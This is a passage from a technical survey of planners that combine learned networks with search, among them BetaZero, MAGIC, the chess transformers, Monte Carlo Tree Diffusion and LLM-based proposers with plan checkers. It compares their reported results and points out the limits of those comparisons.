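LP-BTS beat HQARRF-SC by an average of 0.0066, or fewer than two sensors in 250, with an interval from −0.0037 to +0.0184. This difference is unresolved under the rules fixed beforehand. LP-BTS did better in 13 scenarios and worse in 16, and its average advantage comes from a few large wins. If the average and the spread stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 85 scenarios.

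LP-BTS uses about 1,200 times as much computing as a hand-written scheduler, for an advantage that may not exist. Measured against a charger that never moves, HQARRF-SC achieves 95% of the improvement that LP-BTS does. The computing time is acceptable here because a decision takes 11% of the average interval between decisions, and limiting the search to 128 simulations would probably cut it to under three seconds. The work of building and training the system is harder to justify.

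LP-BTS beat everything else in the table on all 30 scenarios. However, the comparison with the two rival networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Tao and Wang reconstructed both networks from another group's publication. Both also differ from LP-BTS in their training method and in their list of actions, which is a fixed grid of cells, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

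Tao and Wang also compared LP-BTS with HQARRF-SC in 25 variations of the task. LP-BTS was clearly better in four, clearly worse in three and indistinguishable in 18. The most regular pattern was in the charger's battery capacity, where LP-BTS gained 0.021 with half the normal capacity and lost 0.034 with double. This makes sense if planning helps when energy is scarce and the order of stops matters, while a charger with plenty of energy can react to the next emergency. But with 25 comparisons and no correction for their number, chance alone would produce about one false result.

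### BetaZero: the AlphaZero loop for beliefs

LP-BTS knows the exact charge of every sensor. Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *BetaZero*, applied the same division of work to problems in which the planner has only a belief. (BetaZero is the planner that Moss and colleagues later extended with a failure estimate to make ConstrainedZero.)

BetaZero represents a belief by 500 or 1,000 sampled states. The tree search uses the whole sample, but the network receives only its mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation is essential. In the test problem LightDark, an agent moves along a line and gets +100 points for stopping within one unit of the origin and −100 for stopping anywhere else. Its position readings are noisy everywhere except near a "light" some distance away. If the mean of its belief is at the origin, the agent should stop if the spread is small and walk to the light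 if the spread is large. A network given only the mean can't distinguish these cases, and when Moss and colleagues trained one, it learned poorly.

Training follows AlphaZero's loop but uses simulated episodes instead of games. The network takes the belief at each step and learns to predict how much weight the search gave each action and the total discounted reward that followed. The search uses progressive widening and samples each new action from the proposal network.

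Each simulated step requires updating hundreds of sampled states, so BetaZero can afford few simulations, and with few simulations visit counts are unreliable. Moss and colleagues therefore weight the counts by the values found:

π(b,a) ∝ exp(Q(b,a)) · N(b,a)

Two exponents, left out here, adjust the influence of each factor. In this example, a search has made 21 simulations of three actions:

| Action | Visits N | Value Q | Share by visits | Share by exp(Q) | Combined share |
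|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| B | 8 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Action A ranks first by visits alone because the search tried it early and often, while C ranks first by value alone, though it was simulated only once. The combined rule picks B, which has a high value from a reasonable number of visits. As written, the rule depends on the units of reward, because a difference of 10 points in Q multiplies an action's weight by about 22,000 and makes the visit counts irrelevant.

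The other test problems were RockSample and a mineral exploration task. In RockSample, a rover on a grid uses an unreliable long-range sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. In the mineral exploration task, the agent can drill at any of 36 sites before deciding whether to mine or abandon the project. The figures are average returns over 100 episodes.

| Problem | BetaZero | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Best rival online planner |
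|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, light at 5 | 4.47 | 4.44 | 3.16 | 3.78 |
| LightDark, light at 10 | 16.77 | 13.74 | 12.70 | 5.22 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 20.15 | 10.96 | 9.96 | 20.67 |
| RockSample, 20 rocks | 13.09 | 2.03 | 3.57 | 11.66 |
| Mineral exploration | 10.67 | 8.67 | 9.75 | 9.43 |

The benefit of search depends heavily on the problem. Search adds nothing to the policy network's return in the easier LightDark, but raises it more than sixfold in the larger RockSample. In mineral exploration, the four figures are indistinguishable because the standard errors are above 2. Search without learning also does badly in the larger RockSample. POMCPOW, an established planner, scores 4.03 there without hand-written guidance and about 10 with it. Running the guided version for up to ten million iterations improves its score little further.

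Moss and colleagues tested two variants of BetaZero, one of which gives each new action a starting value from the value network. Their main results use whichever variant did better on each problem, which weakens some of these comparisons. The weaker variant scores 14.45 in the harder LightDark, close to the policy network alone, and 11.00 in the larger RockSample, slightly below the best rival. Both variants show a large gain from search in RockSample, but BetaZero's lead over other planners is less certain.

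The policy network's proposals mattered even in LightDark, which has only three actions. Training failed there when BetaZero drew new actions uniformly instead of from the network.

### Driving through a crowd

Planning in dense traffic is difficult even though the car has only nine actions (change lane left, change lane right or stay, combined with accelerating, braking or neither), because the planner can't see which route each nearby driver intends to take or whether the driver is paying attention. *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) trained networks to imitate a belief-tree search and then used them to guide the same kind of search in a simulated car. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) used the guided planner to produce new training data, so that the planner and networks improve together.

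LeTS-Drive places more limits on its value network than the other systems do. For each new belief in the tree, the planner computes a lower bound on the value from simulated continuations and an upper bound from a simple formula. If the network's estimate falls outside these bounds, the planner uses the nearer bound instead. For example, if the bounds are −40 and −20 and the network predicts −5, the planner uses −20. Some passes through the tree also ignore the policy network.

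With these precautions, Cai and Hsu proved that the planner, given unlimited time, finds the same plan as HyP-DESPOT, the unguided search it is built on. That plan's shortfall from the optimum shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of sampled futures. A bad network can therefore slow the search but can't change its eventual result. But a car typically has a second or less to decide, and the guarantee implies little about the plan found in that time.

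In simulated city traffic, guided search produced better driving than HyP-DESPOT alone. Versions that kept learning from the guided planner needed less data and eventually drove better than a version trained once on unguided searches. In the charging study, by contrast, retraining on the planner's own searches made no measurable difference. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Tao and Wang retrained once, starting from a network that already imitated a good expert, while Cai and Hsu started from networks with random settings and retrained them continually.

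Moss and colleagues ran the LeTS-Drive planner on their own test problems. In the larger RockSample problem, LeTS-Drive scored 9.68, BetaZero scored 13.09, and the unguided DESPOT planner with simple fixed bounds scored zero. Moss and colleagues suspect that LeTS-Drive wastes simulations by adding every action to the tree, which would matter more with RockSample's 25 actions than with nine. Guidance did not help in mineral exploration, where LeTS-Drive scored 3.17 and DESPOT scored 5.29, though DESPOT had bounds computed from privileged information.

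### Chess without search

The strongest evidence against the need for search at decision time comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a search-based chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, producing 15.3 billion labelled examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without simulating any replies.

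On Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain this result.

The network's rating against computer opponents on the same website is much lower, at 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is because humans resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings aren't on the same scale, and programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish in clearly won positions, where it tended to switch between equally good moves without finishing the game. When the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation matched, played Stockfish's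 top choice among them.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Both programs played with and without their tree search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

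These are Elo ratings, on which a lead of 200 points predicts about 76% of the points in a match. Search adds at least 440 Elo to each program, enough to take more than 90% of the points from the same program without search. The transformer scored 2299 in this tournament, about the same as Leela's policy network, and Stockfish with the time limit used for labelling scored 2711. The network therefore learned much of what Stockfish finds by searching, but was still 412 points weaker. Increasing its size was giving diminishing returns, and doubling it from 136 to 270 million parameters had added only 40 points.

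Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) later improved a network of this kind in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They started with a transformer that the Leela project had trained to reproduce its search's visit counts, and which was rated about 2374 without search. They had it play against itself, still without search, and rewarded it for winning. The best version gained 17 Elo, give or take 8, but they warn that part of this gain comes from picking the best of many runs. They also avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because the ratings come from online blitz games and matches between programs. None of the networks has played at classical time controls.

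Their measurements show fairly well what the network lacks without search. The original network finds a forced checkmate in one move 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 92.6% for a mate in three and 58.0% for a mate in five. When it fails a puzzle, the right move is its second choice 71% of the time. A planner that examined only the network's top two moves would therefore consider the winning move in most of these failures, so a network that is unreliable on its own can still be excellent at proposing moves for a planner to check.

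Puzzle accuracy can also be a misleading measure of playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network only on puzzles, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo.

The top chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale for computer programs that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. A smaller experiment in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) took proposals from either a trained network or a hand-crafted heuristic and tested each with and without search. Search helped both, but with search the network averaged only 9% to 19% against the heuristic, and individual training runs ranged from 0% to 64%. As in the charging study, a good hand-written rule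 can match or beat a learned one.

### Search in training and search in use

The transformer plays chess without searching, but it learned from the results of searches run beforehand. Labelling its training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single processor. AlphaZero's policy network, Leela's transformer and the charging planner's proposal network also learned by imitating tree searches.

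Whether the labelling is worthwhile depends on how often the same kind of decision comes up. Chess has fixed rules and an enormous supply of recorded games, so one large labelling effort can serve any number of later games. Search at decision time works on the current position, which is more useful when the position is unusual or the right answer lies several steps deep. The decline in performance from mates in one to mates in five is consistent with this, and so is RockSample, where the best route depends on the rover's latest sensor reading.

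A network that imitates a fixed teacher is also unlikely to get much better than the teacher, as Ruoss and colleagues note about their own method. AlphaZero avoids this limit because its teacher is the network plus search, so the teacher improves whenever the network does.

Ablations that remove the search from a system like LP-BTS or BetaZero probably overstate how much search is needed, because they take a network trained to supply a search with candidates and judge it by its first choice alone. A network trained to act alone might close some of the gap. Miłosz and colleagues identify two mismatches between the network's training and its use without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and the training positions come from games played with search, which a weaker player wouldn't reach. The overstatement looks small in chess, where correcting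 both mismatches gained about 17 Elo, compared with the 440 or more that search adds, although the correction consisted of only about 2,000 training steps.

### The limits of an exact simulator

In nearly all these experiments, the planner simulates the future with the same rules that later decide the outcome. LP-BTS uses an exact copy of the charging simulator, including the automatic returns to base. Chess programs have the rules of chess. BetaZero is given correct models of how its test problems behave, which is standard in POMDP research, and Moss and colleagues list this as a limitation. In these searches, only the proposals and the values at the ends of branches are learned.

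This setting favours search because LP-BTS can predict the result of each stop exactly. If three sensors survive because of a stop in its simulation, three will survive when the charger goes there. In a real field, batteries age, sensors drain faster in the cold, and a track may be too muddy to drive at 5 metres a second. The search would then compare stops using wrong predictions, and the 3.5 sensors it saves in simulation could easily disappear. These errors would also affect the network, since it learned from the same simulator, but it doesn't search for the stop with the best simulated outcome. None of the ablations measures how quickly the benefit of search shrinks as the model gets worse, or at what point search starts to do harm.

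The crowd-driving experiments come closest to testing a planner with an imperfect model, because Cai and Hsu's planner uses a simplified version of the simulated traffic. But the planner predicts attentive drivers with the same collision-avoidance model that the simulator uses to generate traffic, so its predictions probably match the simulated drivers far better than they would match real ones. Cai and Hsu acknowledge that a network trained on the planner's answers can learn the model's errors, so one of their variants trains the policy network on rewards from the driving simulator. This corrects the network's proposals, but the search that chooses among them still uses the simplified model.

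## Experiments with networks that propose whole action sequences

The mobile charger's planner looked only about two stops ahead, but a robot that moves half a metre at a time may need dozens of steps before it benefits from a good choice. Macro-actions make it feasible to plan that far ahead. If each macro-action lasts eight steps, a tree that would be 24 levels deep in single actions has only three levels, and with eight choices at every node it contains 512 sequences.

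Observations also multiply the number of branches. The belief-tree planner DESPOT limits this growth by drawing a fixed number of random futures, called scenarios, and branching only on observations that occur in them. With 100 scenarios, each sequence of macro-actions leads to at most 100 different beliefs, so the three-level tree has at most 51,200 leaves.

Planning with macro-actions loses some performance because the robot cannot react while executing one, and useful macro-actions are also hard to choose. A robot's motors determine its single actions, but which sequences are useful depends on the situation.

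### MAGIC: macro-actions learned from the planner's values

*MAGIC* (Lee, Cai and Hsu, 2020) trains a neural network to produce a new set of macro-actions for every situation. In one of its tasks, a two-dimensional version of LightDark, the robot gets no position readings outside a strip of light. Each macro-action is a curve defined by three control points and divided into eight steps of equal length. Each control point has two coordinates, so a set of eight curves is a list of 48 numbers, written Φ.

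Training repeats the following steps:

1. The *generator* network takes the belief b and the context c (here the positions of the goal and the light) and outputs a probability distribution over Φ. The program draws one set from it.
2. The planner, a version of DESPOT that branches on macro-actions, searches with that set. It returns the best macro-action and a value v, its estimate of the total reward the robot can expect if it plans with this set.
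3. The robot carries out the macro-action, and the program stores b, c, Φ and v.
4. A second network, the *critic*, learns from the stored data to predict v from b, c and Φ.
5. The generator changes its weights in the direction that raises the critic's prediction.

The critic is necessary because a tree search gives only a number, with no indication of how to change the curves to raise it. A neural network has a gradient. If the critic's prediction rises by 2 points when the end of one curve moves slightly towards the light, the training program can calculate which changes in the generator's weights would move it there. The generator maximises

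E[V̂(b, c, Φ)] + α · H

where V̂ is the critic's prediction and H is the entropy of the generator's distribution, a measure of its spread. The weight α adjusts itself to keep the spread above a minimum, so that the generator continues to try new curves.

A generator trained against a learned critic moves towards any set that the critic rates highly, including sets that the critic overrates. Suppose the critic predicts 70 for a set of sharply bent curves unlike anything in its data. The generator moves towards such curves, the next search uses them, and the planner returns 45. That result enters the stored data, the critic's prediction falls, and the gradient stops pointing towards sharp bends. This correction depends on fresh planner data, since a fixed collection of old searches would not include the 45.

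Nothing similar keeps the planner's values close to the rewards the robot actually earns. The generator learns from v, which the planner estimates with its own model, not from rewards in the environment. If the model's puck slides less than a real one, MAGIC learns curves that suit the model's puck. An error in the critic is less serious because Lee and colleagues discard the critic after training, and the planner simulates every proposed macro-action itself. A generator trained with a faulty critic can waste places in the set on bad macro-actions, but it cannot raise the planner's estimates of their value.

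The other two tasks are Crowd-Driving and Puck-Push. In Crowd-Driving, a vehicle crosses a busy junction with no traffic lights, without information about which way the other drivers intend to go. In Puck-Push, a robot pushes a puck to a goal across two strips where the camera can't see it. The figures below are average total rewards, with standard errors of 2 or less.

| Actions the planner considers | Light-Dark | Crowd-Driving | Puck-Push |
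|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, DESPOT | −96.1 | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| Single actions, POMCPOW | −90.7 | −44.7 | −94.1 |
| Hand-written macro-actions | −30.9 | 13.1 | 34.0 |
| One learned set for all situations | 43.9 | 15.9 | 64.3 |
| MAGIC | 54.1 | 58.6 | 87.9 |

In Light-Dark, MAGIC stopped at the goal in 79% of episodes, compared with 37% for planning with hand-written macro-actions and 5% for DESPOT. DESPOT's search was usually too shallow to show the benefit of a detour to the light.

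The hand-written macro-actions did no better than DESPOT in driving and worse with the puck, so length alone doesn't produce the gain. The fourth row helps separate the effect of learning a set of macro-actions from the effect of adapting that set to the situation. In Light-Dark, a single learned set accounts for 75 of the 85 points between hand-written macro-actions and MAGIC, although some of that may be due to shape, since the hand-written ones are straight lines. In driving, it accounts for under 3 of 45 points, and nearly all the gain comes from adaptation. The adaptation depends surprisingly little on other cars. A generator that received only the vehicle's intended path scored 56.6, so the planner apparently handled the traffic well enough once the curves followed the road.

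The best macro-action length varies a lot between tasks. In Light-Dark, macro-actions of two steps scored −91.2 and those of eight steps scored 54.1. Lee and colleagues tried nothing longer than eight steps, so the best length may be greater. In driving, three steps scored 58.6 and eight steps scored 2.1. Lee and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of learning long macro-actions by gradient, but a car that cannot react for eight steps in dense traffic would also do badly. They chose the best length for each task before making the comparisons in the table.

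Lee and colleagues also tested MAGIC where its model was wrong, which few of the single-action studies did. After training in a simple traffic model, MAGIC drove in SUMMIT, a simulator with realistic vehicle physics. Its average reward fell from 58.6 to 32.2, and its lead over hand-written macro-actions fell from 45 points to 27. On a real robot, MAGIC delivered the puck in 97.5% of trials, compared with 58.5% for hand-written macro-actions and 55% for DESPOT. The standard errors suggest about 40 trials per method, all with the same goal position. In simulation, DESPOT had succeeded in 79% of trials. Lee and colleagues attribute MAGIC's transfer to the random variation in their model, which they had calibrated on the real puck. But DESPOT presumably planned with the same model, so the variation can't be the whole explanation.

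### A smaller generator with memory

MAGIC's generator outputs all the curves at once. *Recurrent Macro Actions Generator for POMDP Planning* (Liang and Kurniawati, 2023) replaces that generator and keeps the critic and the planner. The new generator first compresses the belief and the context into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier outputs, then builds the set one piece at a time, so later pieces can depend on earlier ones. The new generator has about 390,000 parameters, compared with MAGIC's 1.8 million.

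Another, harder task, Navigation 2D, takes place on a map 60 units wide. The robot doesn't know which of two places it started from, can find its position only near scattered beacons, and loses 100 points if it enters a danger zone. Each macro-action, or sequence of actions, is 16 steps long in this task.

| Generator | Light-Dark | Navigation 2D | Crowd-Driving | Puck-Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
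| MAGIC, results of Lee and colleagues | 54.1 | – | 58.6 | 87.9 |
| MAGIC, results of Liang and Kurniawati | 67.0 | 5.7 | 64.8 | 73.1 |
| Compression without recurrence | 80.9 | 7.4 | 59.3 | 92.2 |
| Compression and recurrence | 78.3 | 16.0 | 65.6 | 92.5 |

In Light-Dark and Puck-Push, the version without memory did as well as the recurrent one, so compression seems to have helped more than recurrence there. Recurrence added about 9 points in Navigation 2D, where the sequences are longest.

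The two MAGIC rows are a reason to treat all of these numbers with caution. The same published method scored 13 points higher on Light-Dark in one laboratory than in the other, and 15 points lower on Puck-Push. The standard errors are around 2, but they only measure variation between test episodes, and a new training run can evidently shift the result much further. Changing the depth of the recurrent network affected the Puck-Push score just as erratically, with 92.5 for two layers, 51.9 for four, 75.9 for six and 58.7 for eight. Liang and Kurniawati report that training was sometimes unstable.

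In Navigation 2D, the robot entered a danger zone in 10.9% of episodes with the recurrent generator, 15.4% with MAGIC, and 4.3% with POMCPOW, which searches single actions. POMCPOW had the lowest average reward of the three, −28.1, because the robot usually ran out of time before reaching the goal.

### Drawing a plan out of noise

Bézier curves suit a robot that moves a few steps at a time. *Diffusion models*, the technique behind many image generators, can produce a plan of several hundred steps all at once. This approach began with Diffuser, a program that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes Diffuser's plans as tables in which each column holds the state and action at one time step.

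To train the network, Diffuser takes recorded trajectories, adds random noise to the numbers in the table, and teaches the network to remove it. To plan, it starts with a table of pure noise and removes noise step by step until a plausible trajectory remains. This alone would only imitate the recordings, so Diffuser adds *guidance*, a function J(x) that scores a plan x and shifts the sampling towards high scores:

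p̃(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(J(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the plan under the unguided model. If two plans are equally likely without guidance and their scores differ by 2, guidance makes the higher-scoring one e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. In the maze tests, J is the negative sum of the distances between the planned positions and the goal, multiplied by a guidance strength. Strong guidance therefore favours plans that head straight for the goal, which are the wrong plans when the route first leads away from it.

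A diffusion planner generates states and actions together in one table, so it doesn't need a world model that predicts one step at a time, and it avoids the errors that build up in such a model. But the same network both proposes the plan and predicts where it leads, so if the table shows the robot on the far side of a wall, there is no separate prediction to check it against.

### Tree search over partly finished plans

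Drawing many complete plans and keeping the best is wasteful because it discards the good first half of a plan that ends badly. Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion (MCTD), built by Yoon and colleagues, lets the planner keep that half. It divides a plan of, say, 500 steps into five parts and removes noise from the earlier parts faster than from the later ones, so that each part follows from those before it. This schedule comes from Diffusion Forcing, an earlier diffusion planner without a search.

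Each node in MCTD's tree is one part of a plan. Each branch sets a guidance strength, typically 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2. At 0 the planner imitates the recordings, and at 2 it steers strongly towards the goal. Each round follows the usual steps of tree search, with a UCT rule for selection. The planner generates a new part with one of the five strengths, completes the remaining parts roughly by skipping most of the noise-removal steps, and scores the complete plan. A plan with five parts has 3,125 possible combinations of strengths, of which MCTD tries at most 500.

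Yoon and colleagues tested this in mazes of three sizes, with 50 runs per entry. These are the success rates for a simple point-shaped robot:

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, one plan | 58% | 44% | 0% |
| Diffuser, best of many plans | 60% | 34% | 4% |
| Diffuser, plan forced to end at the goal | 84% | 94% | 30% |
| Diffusion Forcing, no search | 65% | 74% | 50% |
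| MCTD | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The method in the second row used about as many noise-removal steps as MCTD, so computing time alone doesn't explain the difference. A greedy search generated up to 20 candidates at each branching point, kept the best and never went back. It solved about 60% of the medium tasks and none of the giant ones. With an ant-like robot that has to coordinate its legs, MCTD still succeeded in 94% of the giant-maze runs, although for this robot Yoon and colleagues counted the best of three attempts for every method.

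The third row shows how much MCTD's advantage depends on the method it is compared with. For their main comparison, Yoon and colleagues gave every method the same distance-based guidance. Diffuser's original method for mazes instead fixes the goal as the end of the plan and fills in the middle. It nearly matches MCTD in the large maze, and MCTD has a clear advantage over it only in the giant maze.

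Branching also explains less of the gain in the large maze than it appears to in the table. When Yoon and colleagues treated the complete plan as a single part, which leaves a tree one level deep, MCTD still solved 80% of the tasks there in 11 seconds. It solved 90% in 19 seconds with three parts and 100% in 65 seconds with five. With twenty parts, it solved 92% and took 131 seconds, because the search used up its 500 rounds before finishing. The order of noise removal matters more in the giant maze, where MCTD solved only 18% of tasks without the schedule that removes noise from early parts first.

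The planner picks its plan with a hand-written score that penalises physically impossible jumps between consecutive positions and rewards reaching the goal early. The score doesn't check for walls, so whether a plan goes through them depends entirely on what the diffusion model learned from recordings in that maze.

### Making diffusion search faster and longer

MCTD took 264 seconds to produce a plan in the giant maze, while Diffuser took about 6 seconds to produce a single plan, which failed. MCTD spends nearly all of its time removing noise and only 0.05% choosing branches. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) cut the time to 2.4 seconds with two changes.

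The faster planner runs many rounds of search in parallel on the same copy of the tree. To keep them from all choosing the most promising branch, it temporarily counts each round as an extra visit to the branch chosen, which reduces that branch's bonus for the next round. Without these temporary counts, parallel search in the giant maze took 221 seconds instead of about 13. The other change is to plan only one in every few steps and leave the rest to a low-level controller, so the network has a shorter table to remove noise from.

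Success in the giant maze stayed at 100% for the point robot and fell from 94% to 90% for the ant. In the large maze, it fell from 98% to 80% for the point robot and from 98% to 77% for the ant. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the thinning, which left too few training examples of some starting positions. The speeds also come from tests on a server with eight graphics cards, hardware that few robots carry.

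The length of the recorded trajectories is a harder limit. When the recordings covered only 100 steps, MCTD with regular replanning solved 90% of the medium-maze tasks but only 20% of the large-maze tasks, where Diffuser with replanning solved 34%. Each new plan could look good over its 100 steps and still lead to a dead end. To avoid this, *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (Yoon, Cho and Ahn, 2025) builds a tree in which every node is a complete short plan that starts where its parent ends.

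The most successful version picks waypoints from the training data, generates plans between them, and stores these as a graph before any task arrives. When given a task, the planner connects the start and the goal to the graph and runs an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. It solved every giant-maze task for the point robot, with plans about ten times as long as the training trajectories. The shortest-path algorithm is exact, but the connections are predictions from the diffusion model. If one of them wrongly cuts through a wall, it will probably be shorter than the valid route, and the algorithm will select it.

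### Searching around a robot policy's action chunks

Many current robot policies take a camera image and predict a *chunk* of the next several actions. A planner can treat this chunk as a proposal without any retraining. In *Look Ahead*, Zeer, Shbib and colleagues (2026) tested this on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot must push a T-shaped block onto a matching outline within 300 steps. An attempt succeeds if the block covers at least 95% of the outline.

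The planner adds random noise to the policy's chunk of actions to make several variants, and simulates each one from a saved copy of the current state. It keeps the few results with the best coverage, uses the policy to generate a new chunk from each, and repeats the process. This is *beam search*, and the number of results kept is the beam width. The robot then carries out the start of the chunk that led to the best result, and the planner begins again.

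The table gives the outcomes of 50 attempts for each setting, all with a depth of four chunks. The settings determine the number of simulated chunks. For example, eight variants and a beam width of four give 8 + 3 × 4 × 8 = 104.

| Variants | Beam width | Simulated chunks per decision, at most | Success | Total reward | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | 0 | 0% | 39.4 | 2 s |
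| 4 | 2 | 28 | 18% | 90.9 | 10 s |
| 8 | 4 | 104 | 18% | 103.2 | 47 s |
| 8 | 8 | 200 | 10% | 92.2 | 87 s |

Nine of 50 attempts succeeded with the search and none without it. That difference is too large to be due to chance, so the search clearly helps, but 82% of attempts still fail. The variants all lie close to the policy's own chunk, so if the right move is to go round and push from the other side, adding small amounts of noise won't find it. Zeer and colleagues suggest testing stronger policies to see when adding search is more worthwhile than improving the policy.

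The widest beam took almost twice as much computation as the next one and did worse. The drop from nine successes to five could be luck, but the total reward fell too. The simulator is exact here, which rules out wrong predictions, so the cause is probably the score, which measures coverage after four chunks. This score can undervalue turning the block round, which may reduce coverage before increasing it, and a wider beam finds more ways to gain a little coverage immediately. Looking further ahead didn't help either. With four variants and a beam width of two, depths of two, four and eight chunks all gave 18%.

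Much of the search was also unnecessary. With four variants and a beam width of two, the planner chose the policy's original chunk in about 42% of decisions. Zeer and colleagues therefore added a test that simulates the original chunk first and starts the full search only if coverage would fall by more than 0.05. This cut the runtime to about a third without reducing the success rate. The test misses chunks that achieve nothing, because they don't lower coverage. Zeer and colleagues present it as a way to save computation and don't claim that it guarantees safety.

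A real robot has neither a saved copy of the world nor a direct reading of coverage, and Zeer and colleagues didn't measure how errors in either would affect the results. VLA-Reasoner, a 2025 system for robot policies that follow language instructions, runs a tree search with a learned world model, so it lacks the exact predictions available in PushT.

### Language models as proposers

For tasks described in words, a language model can propose the action sequence. If asked how to put the milk on the table, it will suggest opening the fridge, taking out the milk and carrying it over, even without training on that particular house. But it has no information about the current state of the house or the robot, so the plan may fail because the milk is on the counter or the robot's hands are already full.

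In 2023, Zhao, Lee and Hsu addressed both problems with LLM-MCTS, a planner for simulated household tasks in which many objects are out of sight. A language model supplies the initial belief about where objects are and suggests actions, which the tree search uses to set the probabilities in its PUCT bonus. The planner then simulates the suggested actions in houses sampled from that belief.

Suppose the model gives the milk a 60% chance of being in the fridge, 25% on the counter and 15% on the dining table. The planner's search sends the robot to the fridge first. If the fridge is empty, Bayes' rule raises the probability for the counter to 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, and for the table to 37.5%, and the planner reruns its search with these new probabilities. A language model that only wrote out a list of steps would have needed to include in advance what to do if the fridge was empty.

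When the same model suggests actions and generates the simulated houses used to check them, the check can miss the model's mistakes. If the model gives no probability to milk being on the bathroom shelf, it probably won't suggest looking there, and no simulated house will have milk there either. No observation can correct this belief, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. The planner needs to give some probability to unlikely places, as in Tao and Wang's 5% precaution.

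In LLM-Modulo, a design that Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2024, a language model proposes a complete plan and a set of checking programs decides whether it is correct. If a checker finds an error, for instance that step four needs a free hand and the robot is holding a cup, the system adds the error to the prompt and asks the model for another plan. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the allowed number of attempts runs out. Exact checkers judge correctness, while less reliable critics, including language models, may judge softer criteria, such as whether the plan suits the user's preferences.

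With an exact checker, the coverage formula for single draws also gives the chance of solving the task, because the checker recognises any valid plan the model produces. If a tenth of the model's plans are valid and the attempts are independent, 15 attempts produce at least one valid plan with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. Real attempts aren't independent. Error messages can improve later attempts, but a model can also keep repeating the same mistake.

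The published success rates for LLM-MCTS and LLM-Modulo were measured with language models that are now several generations old. A current model probably needs fewer attempts, which changes how much computation the loop takes, but the checker's acceptance of a plan means the same thing whichever model proposed it.

A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful. If it accepts every valid plan but also 5% of the invalid ones, and a tenth of the proposals are valid, then 0.045/0.145, or 31%, of the accepted plans are wrong. Generating more proposals doesn't lower this share. On a harder task, where only one proposal in a hundred is valid, 83% of the plans the same checker accepts are wrong.

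### What an exact checker certifies

An exact checker works from a formal description that lists the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. Starting from the initial state, the checker tests each action's conditions and applies its changes in turn, then tests whether the goal holds at the end. For example, suppose cube A is on top of cube B, cube C is beside them, and the goal is to place B on C. The plan "put B on C" fails because A is on top of B. The plan "put A on the table, then put B on C" passes. Passing the check proves that a plan reaches the goal in the world that the description defines.

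The proof doesn't account for facts missing from the description. A wet cube may slip out of the gripper, C may be too close to the edge of the table, or a person may move A in the meantime. Adding rules brings the description closer to the real task, but somebody has to think of each rule. If the start state comes from a camera, the proof also depends on the camera identifying the cubes correctly.

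Yoon and colleagues provide a rough measure of this gap by testing MCTD with rules of this kind on a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. A plan scores zero if it moves several cubes at once, leaves a cube hanging in the air, puts a cube where another one already is, or moves a cube with another on top. With these rules and regular replanning, MCTD completed 50% of the tasks with two cubes. A low-level controller carries out the planned movements, and when Yoon and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on single cubes, success rose to 78%. With four cubes, it rose from 0% to 24%. The planner and the rules stayed the same, so at least 28 percentage points of the failure rate on two-cube tasks came from the arm being unable to do what the plan required, which the rules don't check.

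A valid plan can also fail often. If each of 20 actions succeeds 98% of the time and one failure ruins the plan, the whole sequence succeeds about 67% of the time. A checker that only tests conditions and effects still accepts it. To reject it, the checker would need the success probability of every action, which a robot can usually only estimate from experience.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Text2Motion, a planner that uses a language model to propose sequences of learned skills, such as picking up or pushing an object. A learned value function estimates the chance that each skill will succeed from the state the previous skills leave, and the planner multiplies these estimates to approximate the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. In Agia's experiments, this feasibility check was necessary for tasks in which one movement limits the next,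 such as when a robot grips a tool in a way that later prevents it from using it.

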